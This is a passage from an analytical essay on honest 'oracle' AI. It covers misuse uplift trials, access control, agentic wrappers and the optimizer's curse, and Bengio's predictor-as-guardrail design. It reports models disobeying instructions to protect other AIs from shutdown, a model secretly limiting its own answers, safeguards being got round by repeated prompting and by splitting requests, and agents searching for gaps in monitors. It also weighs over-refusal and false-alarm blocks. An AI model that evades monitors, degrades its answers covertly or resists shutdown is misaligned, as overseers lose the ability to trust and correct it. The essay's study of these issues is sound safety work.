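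Another option is to disclose the speaker's aim. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people are less persuaded by a chatbot when they know it intends to persuade them, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a general warning helps. In *Just the Facts*, however, a warning made no detectable difference, perhaps because a speaker's aim doesn't make good evidence any weaker. Developers also can't disclose an aim they don't know about, and the judge in the prosecutor example was steered despite knowing the prosecutor's aim.

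An oracle can easily give a balanced answer when it has a complete list of the evidence. If there have been five trials of the scanner, it can report all five or choose two at random. But nobody has a complete list of everything relevant to buying a scanner, so somebody has to decide what belongs on it. Giving each side equal space would make a baseless conspiracy theory look like an open question. Deliberately contradicting people doesn't provide balance either. When Batista and Griffiths had the AI choose examples that contradicted people's guesses, only 14.1% found the rule, about half as many as with random examples.

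A better standard has to refer to the listener. An answer could count as candid if it leads a person to the decision they would make with everything the oracle knows and time to think. The prosecutor's investigation fails this test in 30 cases out of 100, because a judge who knew everything would not convict an innocent defendant.

To meet this standard, the oracle must predict what its listener would endorse, though it does not have to share the listener's goals. This prediction is difficult because what people conclude after long thought can depend on what they read first and how someone presented it, so "time to think" does not rule out the steering that the standard is supposed to prevent. ARC's example of an advertisement that changes a person's values years later is an extreme case. The oracle would need to distinguish changes of mind that the person would welcome from those they would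 regard as damage. That brings back part of the value alignment problem, although only for one listener and one decision at a time.

Users can avoid some of this difficulty by asking more questions, which an honest oracle cannot answer falsely. Specific questions work better than "Is there anything you could tell me that would change my mind?", because a persuasive enough oracle could nearly always find some selection of truths that would do so. The hospital could ask every time how often a machine breaks down, what it costs to run, whether a better one is due within a year and what the strongest reason is for not buying it. A fixed list also stops the oracle from choosing the topics, but it protects the hospital only against problems that someone thought to include, and the hospital still has to notice if the oracle declines to answer.

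## Misuse of an honest oracle

Honesty makes an oracle more useful both to a hospital that asks about a scanner so that it can treat its patients better and to a person planning an attack, because both want true answers.

Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if the attacker gets bad advice about any of them. If an oracle is right about each step 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the whole plan is sound only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it is sound about 82% of the time. A patient attacker can improve these odds by testing some steps and correcting mistakes. An oracle that says when it is unsure makes this easier by showing which steps need testing, while an attacker who can't trust the oracle has to test them all.

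If such an attack succeeded, the oracle would have helped cause a disaster without misleading anyone. Misuse is therefore another counterexample to the claim that an oracle plan needs only honesty.

### Attackers, rulers and dangerous knowledge

When many people can use an oracle, even very rare intentions to cause harm matter. If one person in ten million would try to cause mass deaths and a billion people had access, about 100 would-be attackers would have expert help.

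Restricting access to a few people could let them gain power over everyone else. A company or government with sole use of a very capable oracle could ask how to break its rivals' codes, anticipate their plans or win over their voters. It might gain more power than anyone could later take back.

An answer can also do harm when everyone involved means well. Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* uses that term for risks that come from spreading true information. Suppose a mathematician asks an oracle, out of curiosity, for a fast way to break a common kind of encryption, and publishes the answer. Criminals could read private messages until everyone had replaced their software. The method could not be taken back once it was published, and even people who heard only that it existed might decide it was worth looking for.

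Measures against one of these harms can make another worse. Restricting access to the oracle keeps it from attackers but gives more power to whoever controls access. Publishing every answer reduces that power, but it also spreads dangerous knowledge.

### The people who choose the questions

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that an oracle could have as much power when directed by its creators as when acting on its own. They suggested that the people in charge publish lists of questions, make decisions by supermajority vote, and include a clause telling the oracle not to answer disruptive questions.

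A supermajority makes it harder for a faction to take control. Suppose nine people vote on each question, and each has an independent 20% chance of being willing to abuse the oracle. The chance that at least five are willing is about 2%, but the chance that at least seven are willing is about 0.03%. The chances are unlikely to be independent, though, because the nine people probably work for the same organisation and the prospect of enormous power would tempt them all at once.

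If operators publish a list of the questions they plan to ask the oracle, outsiders can object before any are asked. This works only if outsiders can confirm that the operators ask nothing else, and some questions are too dangerous to publish, such as one about weaknesses in a country's power grid. The oracle's honesty helps outsiders if the operators let them consult it too. An inspector could ask whether the answer to a listed question would let the operators seize control, and the operators could not rely on the oracle to lie for them.

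The clause about disruptive questions conflicts with the Pivotal Tool story, because few acts would be more disruptive than its decisive one. An answer that made that act possible might also let the oracle's users stop anyone from opposing them. This is a large part of why Dai rated the story high for reliance on human safety, and an honest oracle does not reduce that reliance.

### Trials with novices

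Researchers can partly measure how much AI answers help attackers today. They compare people who have AI with people who don't, and call the improvement in performance "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested hands-on laboratory work related to producing viruses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used problems that people could solve at a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) used simulated hacking challenges.

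| Trial | Participants | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices over eight weeks | Internet only | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people with different levels of skill | No AI | Mostly no statistically significant difference |

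The laboratory result offers limited reassurance because only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks. This was far fewer than the researchers had planned for, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish. The models had no safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests, so such blocking does not explain the weak result.

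The result from the computer-based study is less alarming than it looks. *Novice Uplift?*, a post on the blog thinkingaides, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so novices with AI were still usually wrong. They beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores, but the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The researchers also assigned only some of the participants at random. But the models alone often outscored the novices using them, which suggests better users could have got more out of them.

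One explanation for the gap between the two biology studies is that answers cannot replace manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies another from the laboratory trial's records, which is that many people with AI had plans that could not have worked. In one task, people had to choose the right components before doing any work by hand. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 27 used the wrong components in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

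Of the people with a sound plan, 41% succeeded, compared with 20% of everyone who requested materials. If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed good advice, and had been equally skilled, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. Their skill may have differed, however, since people who choose the wrong components may also make more mistakes by hand. Still, this is the most direct evidence that more reliable answers would make misuse easier. The models' errors probably came from a lack of knowledge rather than dishonesty, so greater knowledge would have removed them but honesty alone would not. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes.

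Other evidence suggests that the need for manual skill may not protect people for long. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and others, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals may be relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Most trials test people working alone, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends studying groups too, because a group could divide the work among people with different skills.

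The hacking trial became outdated even faster. Novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to complete the easiest challenge, and more technical participants were 5 points more likely, but almost nobody completed the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. This does not show that a chatbot would now help a novice as much, because the agents did the work themselves. A person using a plain oracle still has to understand each answer and carry it out.

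### What a developer concluded

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether the model crosses the lower threshold, but treats it as having done so. With safeguards in place, the company judges the risk of catastrophe to be low but not negligible.

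Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross the higher threshold because its original ideas are weak, its strategic judgement and calibration are poor, and it makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. People would want a good oracle to be well calibrated and to avoid such mistakes, but fixing these two faults would make it more dangerous to share as well as safer to trust.

These judgements are also becoming less clear-cut. In June 2026, Anthropic described its decision on the higher threshold as much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November, the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos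 5.1* calls for new tests and independent risk assessments, which would be a sensible check on a company judging its own product.

### Whether refusal requires values

An oracle can refuse a dangerous question without lying, but somebody has to decide which questions are dangerous. If the oracle needs good values to decide, the plan depends on value alignment after all.

The decision whether to answer a request can already be made outside the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), classifiers block high-risk hacking requests and most biology research requests to Fable, and a different Claude model answers instead. The classifiers apply a policy that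 people wrote, even if the underlying model would have answered the request.

The policy still contains a judgement about harm. Let *p* be the probability that someone asking a question would use the answer for an attack, *H* the harm the answer would then add, and *B* its benefit to anyone else. Refusing does more good than answering if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

If one asker in a million is an attacker, refusing to answer is worthwhile only if the harm an attacker could do with the answer is at least about a million times the benefit to a legitimate asker. That could be true of a question about a pandemic virus but not of one about yeast. An honest oracle could help estimate *p*, the share of askers who are attackers, and describe what each answer would make possible, but it could not settle how much delay to medical research people should accept for a slightly lower chance of an attack.

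Anthropic has adjusted its safeguards several times. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85% because too many were false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 then had about 40% fewer biology blocks and about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the newer safeguards just as robust, so better classifiers may explain much of the change. But people still have to decide whether virologists should bear more inconvenience than other biologists.

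Refusals can also be easy to get around. In the hacking trial, half of the people with AI met refusals. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up attempts, which slowed them down but did not necessarily stop them. In the computer-based biology study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. An attacker can also split a project into questions that each look harmless.

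Honesty also makes misuse harder to prevent, because a refusal can reveal the answer. Suppose someone asks whether each of ten methods would work, and the oracle answers "no" to nine and refuses to discuss the tenth. The person can then infer that the tenth works. A dishonest oracle could hide this by answering "no" to all ten questions, but an honest one has to refuse them all. Its rule for refusing must therefore depend on what people ask and not on whether the true answer is dangerous, so it also blocks many harmless answers.

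Developers may want to limit misuse by secretly making answers worse. This might waste an attacker's time, but it would undermine an oracle plan, because users who know that some answers are deliberately poor have a reason to doubt every disappointing one. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 at first limited its own effectiveness on requests related to building highly capable AI, without telling users. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic dropped this practice within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction, and that users now see when a block sends them to a weaker model.

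Refusing to help with a small number of catastrophic harms looks more like following an externally imposed rule than like value alignment. Nearly everyone wants to prevent a pandemic, and an oracle can refuse to help cause one without taking a position on how people should live. The clause against disruptive questions is much closer to value alignment. An honest study of a country's prisons might bring down its government, and an oracle would have to decide whether that would be a harm or an overdue reform. People could write narrower rules so that the oracle doesn't have to decide, but those rules would reflect the views of whoever wrote them.

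### Who gets access

Vetting users lets people with good reasons get answers that the public cannot. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for Mythos, which has looser safeguards than Fable. In cybersecurity, attackers can no longer use a bug once defenders have fixed it. Help Net Security quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, who says each round of work with Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

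Vetting also gives power to whoever does it. The hidden limit on Fable 5 affected people trying to build advanced AI, including Anthropic's competitors. A company could sincerely regard such a limit as a safety measure and still profit from it. Governments can control access too. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models was suspended on 12 June 2026, after a US export-control directive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page notes that Fable 5 later became available again. Researchers who depended on the models had to wait for a decision they might have had no say in.

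Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken this kind of control. Users can remove trained refusals with a little further training and do not have to run an outside classifier. Withholding a specialised tool may not work for long either. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can reproduce biology tools from limited public information. If they can, keeping the original tool private offers much less protection.

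Open-weight models make it harder for one company or government to monopolise AI, which is an advantage if the main danger is concentrated power. They are a poor answer to mass attacks, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A system of vetted access can start with strict rules and relax them later. The choice should therefore depend on the worst thing an oracle could help someone do. If it could help a novice cause a pandemic, the case for restricting access is strong, as long as people outside the company can inspect how the company uses the oracle and overrule its decisions.

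Restricting access mostly gains time before similar abilities become widely available. Software makers can fix many flaws in their products in a few months, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. The delay is more useful if people use it to build defences that work whatever an attacker knows, such as better ventilation against airborne disease.

Under some oracle plans, people can also benefit from the oracle without having access to it. In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, patients can use the medicine without being able to ask how to design molecules. A small, supervised group could ask the questions and publish the designs that pass review. This would keep the oracle away from most attackers, but the public would depend on the group to ask about the diseases that matter to them and to publish what it learned.

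## Agents built around an honest oracle

Even without deliberate misuse, an honest oracle can help cause a disaster if software acts on its answers before anyone has read them. An agentic wrapper, for example, asks an oracle about many possible actions, carries out the one with the best answer, and then asks again.

### From answers to actions

Suppose a hospital wants fewer than 1,000 patients on its waiting list by June. Another AI model suggests possible actions, and the hospital gives the wrapper access to its computers. The wrapper then runs a short loop:

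1. For each action *a*, it asks the oracle for P(*G* | *a*), the probability of reaching the goal *G* if the hospital does *a*.
2. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
3. It tells the oracle what happened and starts again.

The oracle might answer 40% for hiring two surgeons, 55% for opening at weekends, and 97% for removing every patient who doesn't reply to a letter within a day. All three answers could be honest and accurate, and the wrapper would remove the patients. The oracle still has no goal of its own. The danger comes from the goal that somebody gave the wrapper and from the search for ways to reach it. (The SmartVault, which combined a predictor with a search, was an agent for the same reason.)

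Fornasiere and colleagues describe three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness, and "affordances" (the actions open to a system). A good oracle already has intelligence, and a wrapper of a few dozen lines of code can supply the other two.

Planning ahead makes the search much larger. If the hospital has ten options at each of four steps, there are 10,000 possible plans. A wrapper can query the oracle about every plan, even though nobody would read them all.

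### Why search finds the oracle's mistakes

A better goal would protect the hospital's patients, but the search would still cause trouble because an honest oracle's estimates are not exact. Suppose all 10,000 plans have a 50% chance of success, and the oracle's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to have about a 69% chance of success, purely because its error was large and favourable.

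Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse, and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. Its size depends on the number of plans. For *n* equally good plans, the top estimate is too high by an average of roughly

(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

standard errors, according to *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

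| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the top plan | Its apparent chance of success | Its real chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 standard errors | 54% | 50% |
| 30 | 2.0 standard errors | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 standard errors | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 standard errors | 74% | 50% |

When the plans are all equally good, the wrapper can't choose a worse one. But the hospital might go ahead with a plan it would have rejected if it had known the real odds.

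The effect shrinks when some plans really are better than others. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected simulation of three options, the average overestimate falls from 0.85 standard errors when the options are equally good to 0.54 when their true values are one standard error apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

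Errors are more worrying when the oracle is less accurate on some plans than on others. Suppose its standard error is 2 points for 9,900 familiar plans and 10 points for 100 unfamiliar ones, and all the plans are equally good. The best-looking familiar plan will seem about 8 points better than it is, and the best-looking unfamiliar plan about 25 points better. The wrapper will therefore almost always choose an unfamiliar plan, where the oracle is least reliable.

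*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the average for plans of its kind. If real quality varies between plans with standard deviation *τ*, and the oracle's standard error is *σ*, then

corrected estimate = average + *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²) × (estimate − average).

When the plans are all equally good, *τ* is zero and every corrected estimate is 50%. When *τ* and *σ* are equal, the correction halves the apparent advantage.

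An oracle that reported an exact Bayesian posterior, based on a sound prior, would already have made this correction. A real network only approximates the posterior, so a search can still find plans that the network overrates. The correction also requires knowing *σ*, and an oracle may underestimate its error on the plans it models least accurately.

Another partial remedy is to search less hard. A wrapper that picked at random from the best-looking tenth of the 10,000 plans would overestimate its choice by about 1.75 standard errors instead of 3.9. But it would often pass over a plan that really was better.

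### What the oracle would have to volunteer

A person who read the suggestion to remove patients from the waiting list would probably reject it, but the wrapper compares only the probabilities. *Tools versus agents* gives a more extreme example, in which an AI asked to prevent human suffering produces one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. The first plan does little harm on a list that somebody reads, but it could be fatal in a loop that carries out the highest-scoring plan.

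An oracle would therefore have to volunteer much more than the requested number to make a wrapper safe. It would have to report how uncertain each estimate was and how many plans the search had compared, so that the wrapper could correct for selection. It would also have to report serious side effects, especially irreversible ones, and any plan that met the goal in a way its users did not intend. If a plan involved building another AI, the oracle would have to report this and how well it could predict what the new AI would do.

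These warnings are useless unless the wrapper can respond to them. It could pause and call a person whenever the oracle reported a concern, but someone would have to decide which concerns were serious enough to report. If the oracle reported too few, the hospital's patients could still lose their places, but if it reported too many, staff would have to approve so many harmless actions that they might stop reading the warnings.

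Serving a wrapper demands more of an oracle than answering a person's questions honestly. A doctor who feels uneasy while talking to the oracle can ask a new question, but a wrapper asks only the questions its programmer thought of. The oracle therefore has to know what people would object to, even if it does not share their objections. A wrapper with a badly chosen goal is thus another counterexample to the claim that an oracle plan needs only honesty.

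### The dispute over tools and agents

In 2012 people were already arguing about whether developers could leave out the step that carries out a plan. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting this option. He argued that the step is easy to leave out of most software.

Karnofsky thought that building an agent would have more than a 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if its goal were carefully designed to be "Friendly", because its builders would be staking everything on a complicated theory they could not test first. People could test a tool's suggestions one at a time, and could even use the tool to examine proposed goals before giving one to an agent.

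Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do that would not wait for a theory of safe goals either, so security measures were needed to stop them. This is a fair point about a rogue programmer, but it is less helpful when the developers are large companies openly selling agents to customers.

Yudkowsky replied that a planning tool would need most of the same difficult parts as an agent. It would have to work out what its user wanted, model the world, search a huge number of plans and explain the result. The explanation might not help much. If the tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. And if designers scored plans partly by how well people understood them, the tool would be searching partly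 for ways to influence its readers.

In the discussion below *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky objected that "tool" is only a label, and that choosing it does not make the underlying mathematics much easier to get right, though he did not entirely deny that tools might be safer than agents. He also disputed Karnofsky's view that software naturally takes the form of advice. For example, a computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without a person's approval.

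A systems administrator in the same discussion described first writing a program to answer a question, then, once it did so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. If others work the same way, making an oracle more honest and accurate will lead somebody to connect it to a wrapper sooner.

The writer Gwern Branwen turned this tendency into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of it is economic. If people account for a share *h* of the time a decision takes, and software makes the rest *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

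1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If people's work takes up half the time needed for a task, even infinitely fast software only doubles the speed, so a competitor who removes the people gains a large advantage. People may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, players at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later they chose among the computer's suggestions, and eventually they mostly prepared openings.

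Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem. Since an agent can also choose to only answer questions, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data. This is plausible for the best possible systems, but it does not show how large the advantage is. Bengio replies that an honest predictor could recommend experiments for others to run.

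By 2026, the market had moved much as Branwen expected. Agents did most of the work by volume at OpenAI and its business customers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that agents with goals are what the world is "demanding and building". He blamed competition, since a company that held back a dangerous model might fall out of the race. Karnofsky was partly right about how AI would arrive, because most individual customers still ask a chatbot questions. The shift supports Branwen's economic argument better than his argument about intelligence, because it shows what people pay for but not whether acting made the models better at answering.

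Developers, however, also train today's agents with rewards for completing tasks, which can create goals inside the model that nobody wrote down, whereas an auditor can read a simple wrapper's goal in its code. Models have also disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down, and Bengio suspects that this "peer-preservation" comes from imitating human writing. The behaviour of current agents, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about an agent built around an honest predictor.

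### An honest predictor as a guardrail

Separating prediction from action can also make agents safer. In the near term, LawZero wants to use the Scientist AI to check what other companies' agents are about to do. The agent doesn't have to be trustworthy, as long as the predictor judging its actions is honest and good enough at recognising harm.

Suppose an agent running part of a power network proposes to reroute electricity, and its operators have specified a blackout at a hospital as the harm to avoid. The guardrail asks the predictor for two probabilities:

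- the chance of a blackout if the agent reroutes the power, say 0.5%
- the chance if it takes a cautious default action instead, such as leaving the settings alone, say 0.2%

Rerouting would raise the log-odds of a blackout by about 0.9. If the operators had set the threshold at 0.5, the guardrail would block the action and the system would use a fallback, such as keeping the current settings and alerting an engineer.

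A predictor that only answers questions can abstain by not answering, but an agent partway through a task may not be able to stop. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that agents need a conservative default action or policy. The choice of default matters. If a fault already gave the network a 30% chance of a blackout, a proposed action with a 25% chance would pass the comparison even though a much safer one might exist.

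The guardrail should also abstain when the predictor is unsure. Bengio's design would estimate a range around each probability, so an estimate of 0.2% would not be reassuring if the plausible range extended to 10%. He thinks society should choose the threshold, and that it should depend on the kind of harm.

Companies already monitor their agents, but Bengio sees a weakness in both of the usual methods. A small classifier may be too simple to recognise a clever agent's plan, and a large language model may be as untrustworthy as the agent it monitors. An honest predictor would avoid the second problem, but it would avoid the first only if it were capable enough. Training a monitor as capable as the agent could roughly double the computing power needed. Bengio expects a guardrail to need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm.

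### From guardrail to agent

In the April 2026 interview, Bengio made the more ambitious claim that developers can turn the Scientist AI's predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. He had long presented the Scientist AI as a non-agent, and Wiblin says the demand for agents had been the biggest practical objection to it.

The method begins like the hospital's loop. Software queries the predictor for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and uses the answers to choose what to do. But combining the two goals in one probability would not be enough. Suppose one action has a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of serious harm, and another has an 80% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of harm. If success and harm are independent, the chance of succeeding without harm is about 90% for the riskier action and 80% for the safer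 one. An agent that maximised this number would choose the riskier action, which a separate 1% limit on the chance of harm would rule out.

One network would answer the questions about actions and the questions about harm. Developers would train the two abilities together and avoid pushing the agent to exploit cases where the guardrail's estimates were uncertain. Bengio says the resulting agent would have an exponentially small chance of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal of its own accord. He gives the same form of guarantee for the predictor.

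Agents built on the predictor have less published support than the original predictor. Bengio and colleagues list a safety case for such agents as future work. The bound on the chance of training a dangerous predictor relies on never rewarding it for the effects of its answers. An agent has to choose actions for their effects, so a safety proof for agents would have to show that choosing this way does not bring back the pressure that the original design removed.

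### Searching for gaps in the guardrail

The optimizer's curse applies to estimates of harm as well as estimates of success. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 1,000. It will almost certainly block a single dangerous plan, but if a search considers 10,000 of them and the errors are independent, about ten will pass. An agent trained to get its plans approved could do more damage, because it might learn what wrongly approved plans have in common.

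Bengio accepts that no imperfect guardrail can withstand a fully adversarial search. He argues that developers control both the agent and the guardrail, so they need not train the agent to defeat the guardrail, and that the guardrail can reject cases where its own estimate is too uncertain. This should help against errors that the predictor can detect, but it offers less protection against confident mistakes. If the same network serves as both agent and guardrail and wrongly predicts that a chemical is harmless, it may both propose and approve releasing it.

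### Who defines harm

Someone also has to specify what the guardrail should prevent. Bengio thinks it is essentially impossible to write a mathematical formula for harm to people or society, so the design relies on a rougher definition in ordinary language.

An imperfect definition of harm may be good enough for a predictor that isn't trying to get around it, but an agent searching for plans is much more likely to find its gaps. If operators define harm as physical injury, an agent told to cut a company's costs might find a plan that injures nobody but leaves a town without work. A broader definition would catch that plan, but it might also block an ordinary factory closure that the town's council had accepted. The predictor can honestly report what each plan would do to the town, but people still have to decide which losses count as harm.

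### Many copies at once

The published guarantee also doesn't cover interactions between copies of an agent. Suppose 500 pharmacies use copies of the same agent, and each copy orders an extra month's supply of a medicine in case of a shortage. Each copy's guardrail approves its order because one extra order makes almost no difference, but together the orders cause the shortage.

A guardrail could avoid this by predicting what would happen if every copy in the same situation took the same action. But it would need data on how many copies existed and what they were seeing. It would also need to predict the behavior of other companies' agents, whose software it might never have examined. A shared limit on the pharmacies' total orders could prevent this particular shortage, but somebody would have to foresee the problem and set the limit.

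### Competitors without a guardrail

Even a guardrail that worked perfectly would protect people only from the agents that used it. A guardrail would also slow those agents down. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, an agent has about a 13% chance of finishing a 200-step task without an interruption (0.99²⁰⁰). A rival with no guardrail would finish more often, and customers might not notice the added risk.

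Bengio hopes the Scientist AI will be competitive enough for companies to want it, and he expects it to cost about as much to train as current models. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might have the most to gain from trying a different method, and Bengio called the idea plausible. A proven safe design would also make regulation easier, because governments would face less of a trade-off between safety and economic growth.

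But Bengio does not expect technology to be enough. A person who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell an agent to survive on its own. He calls for international agreements in which countries promise to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others. Because anyone who controls an agent's code can remove the guardrail, inspectors would need a way to confirm that it was running.
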